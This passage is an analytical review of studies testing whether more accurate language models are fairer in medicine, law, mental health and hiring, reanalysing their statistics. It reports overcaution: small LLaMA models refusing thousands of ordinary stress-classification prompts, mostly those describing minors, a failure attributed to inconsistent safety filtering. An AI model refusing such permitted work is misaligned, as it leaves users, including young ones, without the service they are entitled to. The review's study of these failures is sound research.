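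Schmidgall and colleagues designed BiasMedQA to study reasoning errors that doctors also make, because earlier work had focused on race and gender. In their appendix, Mekky and colleagues attribute the drops to misleading phrasing, not demographic bias, but when they discuss whether performance predicts fairness, they treat the 14.4 points as a measure of bias. Their other medical examples, such as o4-mini's 92.5% accuracy with a 1.9-point drop, also come from BiasMedQA.

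Even as evidence about robustness, the BiasMedQA result depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. LLaMA-1B loses 5.9 points and GPT-4.1 loses 6.1, but those losses are a quarter of LLaMA-1B's correct answers and 7% of GPT-4.1's. Measuring each drop as a share of the model's neutral accuracy changes the correlation from −0.24 to −0.86. Both measures skew the comparison, because counting points favours models with few points to lose and dividing by accuracy favours accurate models.

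The original study tested six older models. GPT-4 was the most accurate (72.7%), and it and Mixtral were among the least affected by the hints. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were in the middle, with similar accuracy (51.8% and 49.7%), but the hints lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy much more.

### Law

The court cases show the opposite pattern. The LLaMA models have the lowest scores (12% to 25%) and the smallest disparities (1.3 to 1.7 points). The closed models score 46% to 60%, with disparities of 5.0 to 6.9 points. The disparities are standard deviations, so the gap between two groups is twice the reported figure. Based on this pattern, Mekky and colleagues suggest that legal ability may amplify bias.

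The floor effect accounts for much of this, because a model that averages 12% cannot have a large gap. Expressing each disparity as a share of the model's average score makes the comparison fairer:

| Model | Average score, by defendant state | Disparity | Disparity ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 11% |
| Claude 4 | 58.6 | 9.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 10% |
| o4-mini | 52.6 | 10.6 | 20% |
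| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.0 | 6.2 | 13% |
| LLaMA-8B | 24.8 | 2.5 | 10% |
| LLaMA-3B | 14.2 | 1.8 | 13% |
| LLaMA-1B | 12.3 | 2.5 | 20% |

Weak and strong models now have disparities in the same range, and the correlation for this attribute changes from +0.74 to −0.24. Age is a partial exception, because LLaMA-3B and LLaMA-8B have relative disparities of 8% and 5%, while the other six models, including LLaMA-1B, are between 12% and 20%. For gender, no model's disparity exceeds 2.4 points.

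HALF calls these figures "demographic perturbation", but nobody perturbed the cases. The figures compare cases against Central and Eastern European states with different cases against the rest of Europe. Chalkidis and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset, and the category it predicted worst made up 57% of the test cases against the rest of Europe but only 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states. That difference alone could make a model do worse on cases against the rest of Europe.

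The older classifier also helps test whether legal ability causes the gap. It was a small language model trained only for this task, and its disparity between the two groups of states was 8.3 points at an average score of 53.2, close to Claude 4's 9.0 points at 58.6. A large gap evidently does not require the general abilities of a 2025 model.

Chalkidis and colleagues compared this kind of classifier with a simpler one that only weighs words and short phrases, using cases from four jurisdictions and ten attributes, including gender, region and area of law. The more accurate classifier had the smaller disparity on nine of the ten attributes, although sometimes by only a tenth of a point. The exception was the defendant state in the European cases, where HALF also found its largest disparities. A result from that one attribute is weak evidence for a general claim about legal ability.

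Two decisions about the data could also affect the result. Many cases did not state the applicant's gender, so Mekky and colleagues had o4-mini, one of the models under test, infer it from the judgment. They checked 50 of its answers and found no obvious systematic errors. They also discarded invalid predictions, such as articles outside the permitted list. The smaller LLaMA models often produced badly formatted answers, so their scores may be based on a selected subset of their answers.

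### Mental health

In CAMS, the model chooses one of six codes for the cause of a person's distress: bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships, alienation, or no stated reason. In SAD, it identifies sources of stress. Mauriello and colleagues give examples such as unfinished homework and not knowing what to cook for dinner. HALF describes CAMS as a test of eight suicide-related risk factors and SAD as a test for disclosures of suicide, but these descriptions don't match its own prompts or the original papers.

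*Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that HALF adapts, also lists the two datasets as tests of causes, not of suicide risk. Mekky and colleagues place mental health in the severe class for harm weighting because errors in suicide triage can be fatal, but neither dataset tests suicide triage.

The most dramatic result in HALF is LLaMA-8B's on SAD. Its neutral F1 of 59.8% is not far below that of the closed models (62.7% to 67.3%), but its average shift is 14.6 points, against less than 1 for each of them. Most of the shift comes from refusals. LLaMA-8B declined to answer more than 9,900 prompts and LLaMA-3B more than 6,200, and HALF counts the empty answers as errors. The change in F1 was largest by far when the prompt described the writer as a minor:

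| Model | Minor | Adult | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | −35.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| LLaMA-8B | −34.7 | −6.5 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Claude 4 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Each prompt combined an age with a gender and an ethnicity, so the large drops that HALF reports for other groups, such as 16.6 points for Arab writers in LLaMA-8B, probably include many refusals about Arab minors. Refusals about minors may not fully explain LLaMA-8B's results, because its drop of about 6 points for adults and seniors is still much larger than other models'. If Mekky and colleagues used all 1,370 messages in the test set, they sent 8,220 prompts about minors, so LLaMA-8B must also have refused well over a thousand other prompts.

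Whether a refusal is bias depends on what the score is for. A teenager who gets no answer receives worse service than an adult who gets an answer, and Mekky and colleagues are right that this is a kind of discrimination. But they also attribute the failure to inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias. An empty answer doesn't show how the model would have interpreted the message, and to fix the refusals, the developer would have to correct the safety training, not the model's judgment of young people.

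HALF also treats unusable answers inconsistently, discarding invalid predictions in the court data but counting refusals as errors in SAD. Discarding the refusals would have hidden the refusal problem entirely. Reporting each group's refusal rate alongside its accuracy on answered prompts would separate refusals from wrong answers.

A correlation this small can change sign when a few models are removed. Without the two LLaMA models that refused so often, the correlation for SAD goes from −0.19 to about +0.4 across the remaining six. Neither value means much with so few models.

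Five of the six models without mass refusals also lost the most on minors, between 1.0 and 2.9 points. The sixth, LLaMA-1B, gained 0.5. Some of these losses may come from reasonable inferences being counted as errors. A model told that the writer is a child might assign a message about a deadline to "school" instead of "work", but the crowd workers who labelled the messages did not have this information.

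CAMS has no such outlier, but its answer key is less certain. Garg and colleagues describe posts with several plausible causes, from which annotators had to choose the root cause. In one, the writer mentions neglectful parents, the loss of a girlfriend, alcohol and other people's prejudice about obesity. *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data* (2022) reports agreement of 61.28% between trained annotators. The best model in HALF reached an F1 of 44.9%. Some of the answers that changed on CAMS may therefore have switched from one defensible label to another.

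GPT-4.1 has the largest average shift on CAMS, so its fairness score there is only 0.10. But its performance fell by a similar amount for every group, from 1.7 points for adults to 2.8 for seniors, and the drops for men and women differed by only 0.1 points. As on MedBullets, the model seems to be reacting to any added description more than treating groups unequally. LLaMA-3B has a much smaller average shift (0.9 points against 2.4), but its results differ more between groups, from a gain of 2.2 points for minors to a loss of 0.6 for women. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation on CAMS strengthens from −0.5 to −0.8. Excluding a model after seeing its result isn't justified, but the change shows how much one model can affect the correlation when there are only eight.

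### Reasoning, size and hiring

Mekky and colleagues also compare the fairness of o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, with the average of the three other closed models. o4-mini scores higher in the severe class (64.3 against 53.9) but lower in the moderate class (48.3 against 61.0) and the mild class (45.0 against 52.6). Its lower score in the moderate class is mainly due to education and recommendation. They conclude that reasoning models suit medicine and mental health, while general models suit education and summarization.

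The raw numbers are only weak evidence for this. On MedBullets, o4-mini's shift is 0.9 points and the other three average 1.1, a difference of less than one question. Claude 4's shift is smaller than o4-mini's. Much of o4-mini's medical advantage comes from BiasMedQA, where it resists misleading hints unusually well. On SAD it shifts slightly more than the other three do on average (0.8 points against 0.6), and in the court cases it has the largest disparity of all eight models. The clearest evidence in its favour is its shift of only 0.2 points on CAMS. A comparison with one reasoning model also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of that model's other features.

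For size, HALF compares the three LLaMA models:

| Fairness score | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Moderate harm | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| Mild harm | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

The flat first row averages large changes in opposite directions, although Mekky and colleagues read it as a sign that size does not improve fairness where it matters most. In recruitment, the flip rate falls from 37.0% in the smallest model to 30.5% in the next and 19.3% in the largest. On SAD, the shift grows from 0.8 points to 11.2 and then 14.6, mostly through refusals. The three models are also not quite one family, since the paper groups them as LLaMA 3.2 but cites the 8B model as LLaMA 3.1.

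Wang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about size in mental health. They tested ten language models, from one with 1.1 billion parameters to GPT-4, on eight datasets that included CAMS and SAD. On average, the larger models had higher F1 scores and smaller differences in error rates between groups. They covered a much wider range of sizes than HALF, whose largest LLaMA model is small by commercial standards.

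Recruitment contains the strongest link between capability and fairness anywhere in HALF, although Mekky and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. They gave each model 500 pairs of a CV and a job description, then added the candidate's gender and ethnicity. There is no correct answer about whom to hire, so HALF has no neutral accuracy for this task. But if accuracy on MedBullets stands in for general ability, the two orders are almost identical:

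| Model | Accuracy on MedBullets | Hiring decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude 4 | 77.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaMA-8B | 32.4% | 19.3% |
| LLaMA-3B | 30.7% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-1B | 19.3% | 37.0% |

The rank correlation of −0.98 is hard to reconcile with the claim that performance does not predict fairness, at least for the order of the models. However, it may still be mostly a correlation with consistency. LLaMA-1B accepts 48% of candidates, and a model that accepted that share at random would flip about half of its decisions whatever the description said. Mekky and colleagues did not test neutral rewordings of the CVs, so the 37% includes an unknown amount of ordinary instability. The flip rate also does not show whether the changes favoured any group.

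Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in their flip rate, which is how often they reverse their judgments. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests 18 models that grade the work of call-centre staff. Larger models were generally fairer, but GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 81.2% and a flip rate of 6.3%, while GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 79.5% and a flip rate of 10.9%.

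## Experiments on sentencing and case outcomes

HALF compares different court cases, so it cannot show whether a model would sentence the same defendant differently as a woman than as a man. Hu and colleagues tested this on Chinese criminal judgments and reported that models with lower sentencing error were more biased. This is the most direct legal evidence that greater accuracy can come with less fairness, but their appendix shows that the result depends on one or two models and on how they counted bias.

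### The JudiFair experiment

The JudiFair dataset combines 1,100 judgments with 65 details, called labels, that should not normally affect a sentence. Of the labels, 22 describe the defendant or the victim, for example their gender, ethnicity or wealth. Another 27 describe the defence lawyer, the prosecutor or the judge, and 16 concern the circumstances of the crime or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, and writing each judgment once for every value gives 177,100 versions.

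Only one sentence changes between versions. To vary the defendant's gender, that sentence states that the defendant is male, female or non-binary. The prompt then instructs the model to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to return the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. Hu and colleagues tested 16 models. Their main results cover 15 of them, set to always choose the most probable word (a temperature of 0).

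To estimate bias, they fit a regression for each label:

ln(months + 1) = constant for this judgment + effect of the altered detail + error

The constant, called a fixed effect, absorbs everything that the versions of one judgment share, such as the seriousness of the crime. Suppose a model sentences the male defendant to 24 months and the female defendant to 25 in one judgment, and to 120 and 126 months in another. The differences in the logarithm of months plus one are ln(26 ÷ 25) = 0.039 and ln(127 ÷ 121) = 0.048. The estimated effect is their average, 0.044, which means women's sentences are about 4% longer.

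Hu and colleagues count a label as biased if its effect is statistically significant at the 10% level. Each label has one reference value, which leaves 96 comparisons, so a model with no bias would produce about ten significant effects by chance. They use a binomial test to check whether a model produces more than that.

Their other two measures use the same versions. Inconsistency is the flip rate of the sentence, or how often it changes between versions. For imbalanced inaccuracy, they replace the sentence in the regression with the model's error in months.

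### What the models did

Fourteen of the 15 models had more biased labels than chance would explain. Across all 15, an average of 26 of the 65 labels were biased. Most individual effects were a few per cent of the sentence length.

Hu and colleagues conclude that these biases tend to mirror those of human judges and that models generally treat women more leniently, but their detailed results do not support this for gender. Nine models in these results had a significant effect for female defendants, and six of them gave women sentences 4% to 11% longer than men's. Even two models from the same company differed in direction, with Qwen2.5 72B giving women 4% shorter sentences and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B giving them 11% longer ones. Of the eight models with a significant effect for ethnicity, six gave minority defendants sentences 6% to 13% shorter than those of Han Chinese defendants.

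None of the models was accurate. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and even the best model was off by 46 months. The average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so this figure must come mainly from sentences that were far too long.

The table shows seven of the 15 models. The last column, calculated from the appendix, gives the median size of each model's significant effects.

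| Model | Average error, in months | Inconsistency | Biased labels, out of 65 | Typical significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 46 | 55% | 22 | 4% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 17% | 39 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 17% | 26 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62 | 14% | 30 | 3% |
| LFM 7B | 62 | 19% | 26 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 12% | 25 | 3% |
| LFM 40B | 111 | 59% | 12 | not listed |

### Is the accurate model really more biased?

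Across the 15 models, lower error went with more biased labels (p = 0.004). Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in real judgments, and pick up the biases along with them. They give no correlation coefficient, but their results imply an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of −0.70 between error and the number of biased labels. This kind of correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so one extreme model can have a large effect on it:

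| Models included | Correlation between error and number of biased labels |
|---|---|
| All 15 | −0.70 |
| Without LFM 40B | −0.42 |
| Without LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B | −0.65 |
| Without those two and Phi 4 | −0.46 |
| The 13 models with full results at a temperature of 1 | −0.16 |

LFM 40B has by far the largest error and the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation is no longer significant (p = 0.14). The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is not significant even with all 15 models included (−0.43, where about −0.52 is needed).

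The number of biased labels also depends on how noisy a model is. Suppose two models both add 3% to women's sentences on average. In the first, the difference between the male and female versions of a case has a standard deviation of 30%. Over 1,000 judgments, the standard error is 30 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.9 points, so the 3% effect is significant. In the second, the standard deviation is 80% and the standard error is 2.5 points, so the same effect is not significant and the model would appear to have one fewer biased label.

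Hu and colleagues ran 12 of the models again at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of words more random. Average inconsistency rose from 23% to 68%, and the average number of biased labels fell from 26 to 15, while the average error hardly changed (65 months before and 64 after). Phi 4 went from 39 biased labels to 12. Random word choice is unlikely to have made these models fairer. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias, although in their conclusion they also say it may reduce it. Another of their tables lists three more models whose counts rose slightly, from 26 or 27 to 31, but does not give their error or inconsistency.

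However, noise does not explain the whole correlation. LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B are much less consistent than the other models, changing more than half of their sentences, so their low counts are weak evidence of fairness. Without them, the correlation is −0.65 and significant (p ≈ 0.02), but this result depends heavily on Phi 4. Comparing models from the same company also suggests a weak link. The more accurate model had more biased labels in four of six pairs, by 1, 5, 6 and 14, and fewer in the other two, by 1 and 3. The pair that differs by 14 includes LFM 40B.

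The sizes of the effects do not show the same pattern. Phi 4 has the largest number of biased labels but mostly small effects, while LFM 7B has fewer biased labels and a typical effect more than twice as large. Across the 11 models whose significant effects the appendix lists in full, typical effect size has no clear relation to error. However, averaging only the significant effects makes noisy models look less fair than they are, because an effect in a noisy model has to be large to reach significance. Counting significant labels has the opposite bias. A better comparison would use the estimated effects of all the labels, significant or not, and correct for their noise.

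Many of the labels are also unrelated to the people a court sentences or protects. If the count includes only the 25 labels about the defendant, the victim and the crime, its correlation with error is −0.56, or −0.20 without LFM 40B. JudiFair therefore offers little evidence that accuracy worsens the kind of fairness that most concerns a defendant, and no evidence that accuracy improves it.

Hu and colleagues also found that models with a larger number of biased labels had more labels with imbalanced inaccuracy (p = 0.018). Some of this link is arithmetic, because when a model's sentences are too long, adding months for one group also increases the model's error for that group. Mistral NeMo, for instance, gave women sentences 8% longer and was 5.2 months less accurate for them. It gave ethnic minorities sentences 13% shorter and was 6.2 months more accurate for them.

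### Size and release date

Neither a model's release date (p = 0.66) nor its size predicted its number of biased labels. The only hint of a relation with size was that larger models tended to be less consistent (p = 0.084). These tests are weak. Only 11 of the 15 models have public sizes, which range from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and with 11 models a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant. All the models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, so the study could not have detected improvement over a longer period.

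Hu and colleagues say they mostly tested small and medium-sized models that do not reason step by step before answering. Courts and law firms interested in current models would have to repeat the test on them. *JustEva* (2025), a toolkit based on the same approach, makes this easier by letting users connect other models and add labels.

### When human sentences are the answer key

Hu and colleagues measure accuracy against the sentences judges actually imposed, so a model could score better by copying the judges' biases. But simple arithmetic suggests that such copying can explain very little of the difference between the models.

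Even if judges gave men four months more than women for the same offence, a model that predicted the midpoint for everyone would be off by only two months. The errors of the most and least accurate models in JudiFair differ by 65 months, so the gap must come mainly from how well the models estimate the seriousness of a crime or the usual range of sentences.

Hu and colleagues compare every version of a judgment with the sentence the judge actually gave, so copying judges' bias would not improve a model's score on the altered versions. For example, if a judge gave a man 40 months, a model that predicts 40 months for the male version and 36 for the female version is off by four months on the second, while a model that predicts 40 for both has no error.

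The models also cannot have learned all of these biases from court records. Chinese judgments do not normally record a defendant's sexual orientation or personal details about the judge and the lawyers, yet many such labels had significant effects. Phi 4 gave sentences 9% longer when the judge was penniless than when the judge had savings of a million yuan, while LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter in the same comparison. Chinese courts are unlikely to follow either pattern, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the biases may have other origins.

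Their explanation works better for some of the procedural labels. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model that has learned from real judgments may reasonably predict longer sentences from them. This would make it more accurate in an ordinary prediction task, but it counts as bias in JudiFair, where only the name of the court changes. The level of the court and whether the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial were among the labels that most often had an effect. Accuracy and bias could well rise together for these two labels, but neither label is demographic.

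Past asylum decisions can be an unreliable standard for measuring a model's accuracy, even without bias against a group. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (2025) notes that the success rate of refugee claims varies considerably between judges and between cities. If two judges would decide the same claim differently, a model can match both only by taking the judge into account. A model that ignored the judge would treat claimants more equally but agree less often with the recorded decisions. The paper also warns against assuming that uniform outcomes are fair, because this may overlook the legal complexity of the claims. Two claims that look alike in a dataset may differ in legally relevant ways.

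### When the statute sets the answer

One way to avoid a biased answer key is to ask legal questions whose correct answers don't depend on the person's identity. Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) did this for India in *InSaAF*. They combined 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code with about 100 invented actions and asked whether the section applied, for example whether planting a tree is murder. They then varied the person's region, religion, caste or gender, which produced about 74,000 prompts.

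Their fairness score is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer for every group. They combine it with the model's F1 score in a Legal Safety Score:

Legal Safety Score = 2 × fairness × F1 ÷ (fairness + F1)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low result if either part is low. For example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answered "no" to every prompt, so its fairness was perfect but its F1 was close to zero, which gave it a safety score near zero. With plain accuracy instead of F1, the same model would have looked both accurate and fair, because the correct answer was "no" in about 93% of cases. The older LLaMA model changed some of its answers when the person's identity changed, but it was more useful because it sometimes recognized that a law applied.

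The combined score doesn't show whether a model's F1 or its fairness is low. A model with an F1 of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.5 scores 0.64, and so does one with an F1 of 0.5 and a fairness of 0.9. The first applies the law well but changes its answer for at least one group in half of the questions, while the second usually treats groups alike but often gets the law wrong. A court buying a model would need to see F1 and fairness separately.

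Fairness scores also can't be compared across demographic details, because a question counts as a failure if the answer differs for even one group. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving an odd answer for any one group. It would treat both genders alike in 96% of questions, but all 32 regional groups alike in only 52%.

Tripathi and colleagues then trained both models further on questions of this kind. F1 and fairness both ended up high, although at one point in LLaMA's training, F1 dropped sharply while fairness rose. Training on questions with the identities removed worked about as well as training with them included. The result shows that accuracy and fairness can improve together when the correct answer is the same for everyone. But the test questions came from the same template as the training questions, and real cases rarely have such clear answers.

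### Accuracy and confidence on real court cases

FairLex, the collection of court cases from which HALF took its legal test, makes it possible to compare more and less accurate models on real groups. In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) compared two kinds of small language model on FairLex's four datasets, which cover the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese courts. One kind had learned from general text, and the other had also been trained on legal text from these courts. The researchers then trained both kinds in the same way to predict outcomes or classify cases.

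The models with legal training were usually more accurate, and the gaps between groups were usually smaller. These are the gaps between the best-served and worst-served group, calculated from the scores that T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury report:

| Dataset and attribute | Gap in F1, general training | Gap in F1, legal training |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights: applicant's age | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Human rights: applicant's gender | 4.6 | 3.1 |
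| Human rights: defendant state | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| US: direction of the decision | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| US: type of respondent | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| China: region | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| China: defendant's gender | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Switzerland: area of law | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Switzerland: language | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Switzerland: region | 6.3 | 9.7 |

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury conclude that legal training consistently improves performance, but Switzerland is an exception. F1 rose in most regions but fell in the two where it was already lowest, from 64.4 to 62.7 in Ticino and from 64.1 to 62.1 in the group of federal cases. Overall, seven of the ten gaps shrank, two grew and one stayed the same. This comparison is more informative than a correlation across unrelated models because the two versions differ mainly in their training text. However, the classifiers are small, and gaps between real groups may reflect differences in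 their cases.

These experiments mainly concern reliability, meaning whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model gets six out of eight cases right for men and six out of eight for women, but has low confidence in its two errors on men and high confidence in its two errors on women. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, yet a lawyer who double-checks only the low-confidence answers would catch the errors about men and miss those about women.

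One of their measures is how often the model was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, across all pairs of right and wrong answers. A perfect model would score 0% and a random one 50%. In the human rights cases, legal training reduced this from 18.2% to 12.5% for female applicants and from 12.5% to 10.4% for male applicants, which also narrowed the gap between them. But better predictions for a group don't guarantee that the model's confidence will be a better guide to its remaining errors. For applicants aged 35 or under, F1 rose from 40.3 to 42.9, but the share of pairs in the wrong order also rose, from 23.1% to 25.9%.

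T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also report that models are often more overconfident for groups they predict more accurately, but their measure of overconfidence seems to depend on group size. In the Chinese data, it is 1,887 for men, who make up 92% of the training cases, and 151 for women, who make up 8%. The measure can be used to compare two models on the same group, but it is not good evidence that one group gets less reliable predictions than another.

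They also tried training methods designed to reduce gaps between groups. These often made F1 more equal but lowered average F1 or made reliability less equal, and no method worked best everywhere. Chalkidis and colleagues had already found that such methods worked in controlled experiments but failed on their court data, where groups and outcomes are unbalanced and change over time.

### Different answers to the same legal question

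A model can treat two people differently for reasons unrelated to either of them. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave six models practice questions for the US bar exam and standard puzzles about logic and probability. They asked each question 12 times over 30 days, with identical wording and the models' default settings.

One question concerned a murder suspect whose aunt gave the police his pistol. GPT-4 first answered, correctly, that the pistol was admissible because the aunt was a private citizen. On another attempt, it answered that the pistol should be excluded because she had acted as an agent of the police. It gave a confident legal explanation both times.

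Alsagheer and colleagues found that models could do well on legal questions and still be inconsistent, and that the largest model was not the most consistent. They describe GPT-4 both as more consistent than the other models and as more variable than some of them, so their results do not support a precise ranking. They present consistency as part of fairness, since two people with identical cases should get the same answer. But they did not vary any demographic detail, and random changes in answers do not necessarily disadvantage any group, so their results are evidence of noise in legal answers rather than bias.

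### Dialect and wording

JudiFair and InSaAF both state a person's group explicitly, and bias in response to explicit labels may be the easiest kind for a developer to train away. An earlier study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested dialect, a less obvious signal. It gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer. The texts were paired across the two dialects, and in some pairs both had the same meaning. None of the prompts mentioned race.

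Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. They also sentenced defendants who had committed first-degree murder to death significantly more often when the defendants' statements were in that dialect. Larger models were not less prejudiced than smaller ones.

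Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, widened the gap between models' open and hidden attitudes toward African Americans. The top five descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the models were asked directly about African Americans, but all negative, including "aggressive" and "suspicious", when they judged texts in African American English. A test that names the defendant's race could make such a model look fair even if it would judge the same defendant harshly from a statement written in the dialect.

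The study cannot show directly whether accuracy predicts fairness, because the hypothetical trials had no correct answer and model size is only a rough proxy for ability. The models are also old, and the prompts contained much less information than a real case file, so dialect could influence the decision more. Hofmann and colleagues did check whether a general bias against non-standard English explained the stereotypes, and found that it did not adequately do so.

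The wording of a legal problem can still affect more recent models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and rewrote the scenarios in ordinary language, first calmly and then as a distressed person might. The effect varied widely among the three frontier models tested, and at least one was almost completely robust. The rewriting does not represent a demographic group, but people without a lawyer are more likely to describe their problems this way. A benchmark that uses only expert wording would not show which of the three models serves them worst.

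## Clinical experiments with altered patient details

Experts set the answers to medical exam questions in advance, but many clinical decisions have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose a patient has had headaches for a month and the examination is normal. One careful doctor orders a scan and another waits two weeks, and neither is wrong. If a model recommends the scan for 70% of wealthy patients in this situation and 40% of poor ones, a strict marker would find no errors, even though the model treats the two groups very differently.

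High accuracy on both versions of an exam question limits how often a model's answer changes with the patient's details (the flip rate), but it sets no such limit for open decisions, such as how urgently to see a patient or whether to order a scan. A model with a good exam score could therefore have any amount of bias in open decisions, and only experiments can measure it.

### Exam questions

In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka of Aston University tested Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model from a family that dates from 2023. Of the 1,272 MedQA questions they used, 1,129 stated the patient's age in a standard form. They wrote three new versions of each of these, one that swapped the patient's gender, one that added or changed an ethnic group, and one that moved the age by 15 to 25 years.

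| Version | Questions | Accuracy | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,272 | 42.7% | |
| Gender swapped | 1,129 | 40.2% | −2.5 points |
| Ethnicity added or changed | 1,129 | 40.6% | −2.1 points |
| Age changed | 1,129 | 38.7% | −4.0 points |

None of the drops was significant after correction for the number of tests, but the data can't support Ahmed and Sadka's conclusion that the model is demographically neutral. By their own calculation, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.7 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. They argue that the results reflect genuine stability because every observed drop is below 5.7 points, but the audit would miss a true drop of three points about two times in three. Their 95% confidence interval for age runs from no change to a loss of 8 points.

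A paired test of the same answers could have detected smaller effects. The limit of 5.7 points applies to two unrelated sets of questions, but here each altered question can be compared with its original. If 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, a paired test could detect a net change of about 2.6 points. Ahmed and Sadka list one such test, McNemar's test, among their methods but give no result for it.

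The true effect could also be smaller than the one in the table, because the original score includes 143 questions that have no altered version. If the model got 60% of those right, its accuracy on the other 1,129 was 40.5%, and changing the gender or ethnicity made almost no difference.

The answer key may also account for part of the drop. The procedure turns a five-year-old into a 25-year-old but keeps the original answer, even though the change in age can alter the most likely diagnosis. It also swaps gender without removing pregnancy or prostate cases.

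Ahmed and Sadka also split the questions by whether the model had originally answered them correctly, and report that the stability holds in both groups. But this analysis counts 330 correct answers to the original questions, which conflicts with the 543 in their main results. The lower count is an accuracy of 26%, about what guessing achieves with four options, and stability at that level is weak evidence about medical judgment.

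Other exam-based tests have found larger effects. In their review of earlier work, Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 question pairs built from 801 cases, on which twelve models showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points between demographic groups. Ahmed and Sadka cite gaps of more than 10 points, and sometimes up to 28, in models as advanced as GPT-4.1. One of their two sources for these figures is an adversarial dataset, which is designed to provoke failures. It can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often they would appear in ordinary questions.

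*Beyond Accuracy* comes closest to comparing exam accuracy with demographic stability on the same questions. It tests six general and medical models, including GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5 and a version of DeepSeek R1. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, was the most accurate, with 87.1% of its answers right. It also changed the fewest answers when a demographic description was added to the question (16.0%, against 20.3% for all six models together). OpenBioLLM 8B, another medical model, changed the most.

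This agrees only weakly with the optimistic hypothesis, because the most accurate of six models would also be the steadiest one time in six if accuracy and stability were unrelated. A 16% rate of changed answers is also high for such an accurate model. Even if all its wrong answers had changed, they would account for only about 13 points, so the added description must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 3% of comparisons or more.

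The study also used GPT-4o mini to flag stereotypes in the models' explanations. GLM-4.7 Flash had the highest rate of flags, although another model changed more answers. No clinician checked these flags, and GPT-4o mini was one of the six models being tested.

### Patients' messages

Doctors' offices increasingly use language models to help answer messages from patients. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models' advice depends on who seems to be writing and how they write. The study used 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, after removing conditions specific to one sex. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

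The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Two changed or removed the patient's gender. Two changed the tone, making the patient sound unsure ("I think", "maybe") or dramatic ("Oh god"). The other five changed only the typing, by adding exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or by putting the text in all lowercase or all capitals. Each model answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then classified each answer by whether it recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, whether it recommended visiting a clinician, and whether it recommended a resource such as a test.

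The models can answer the same message differently each time, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which answers changed when they resent an identical message. The figures below are the remaining changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer for comparison, and shows patients who needed care but whom a model told to stay at home only after the message was altered.

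| Alteration | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Resource advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
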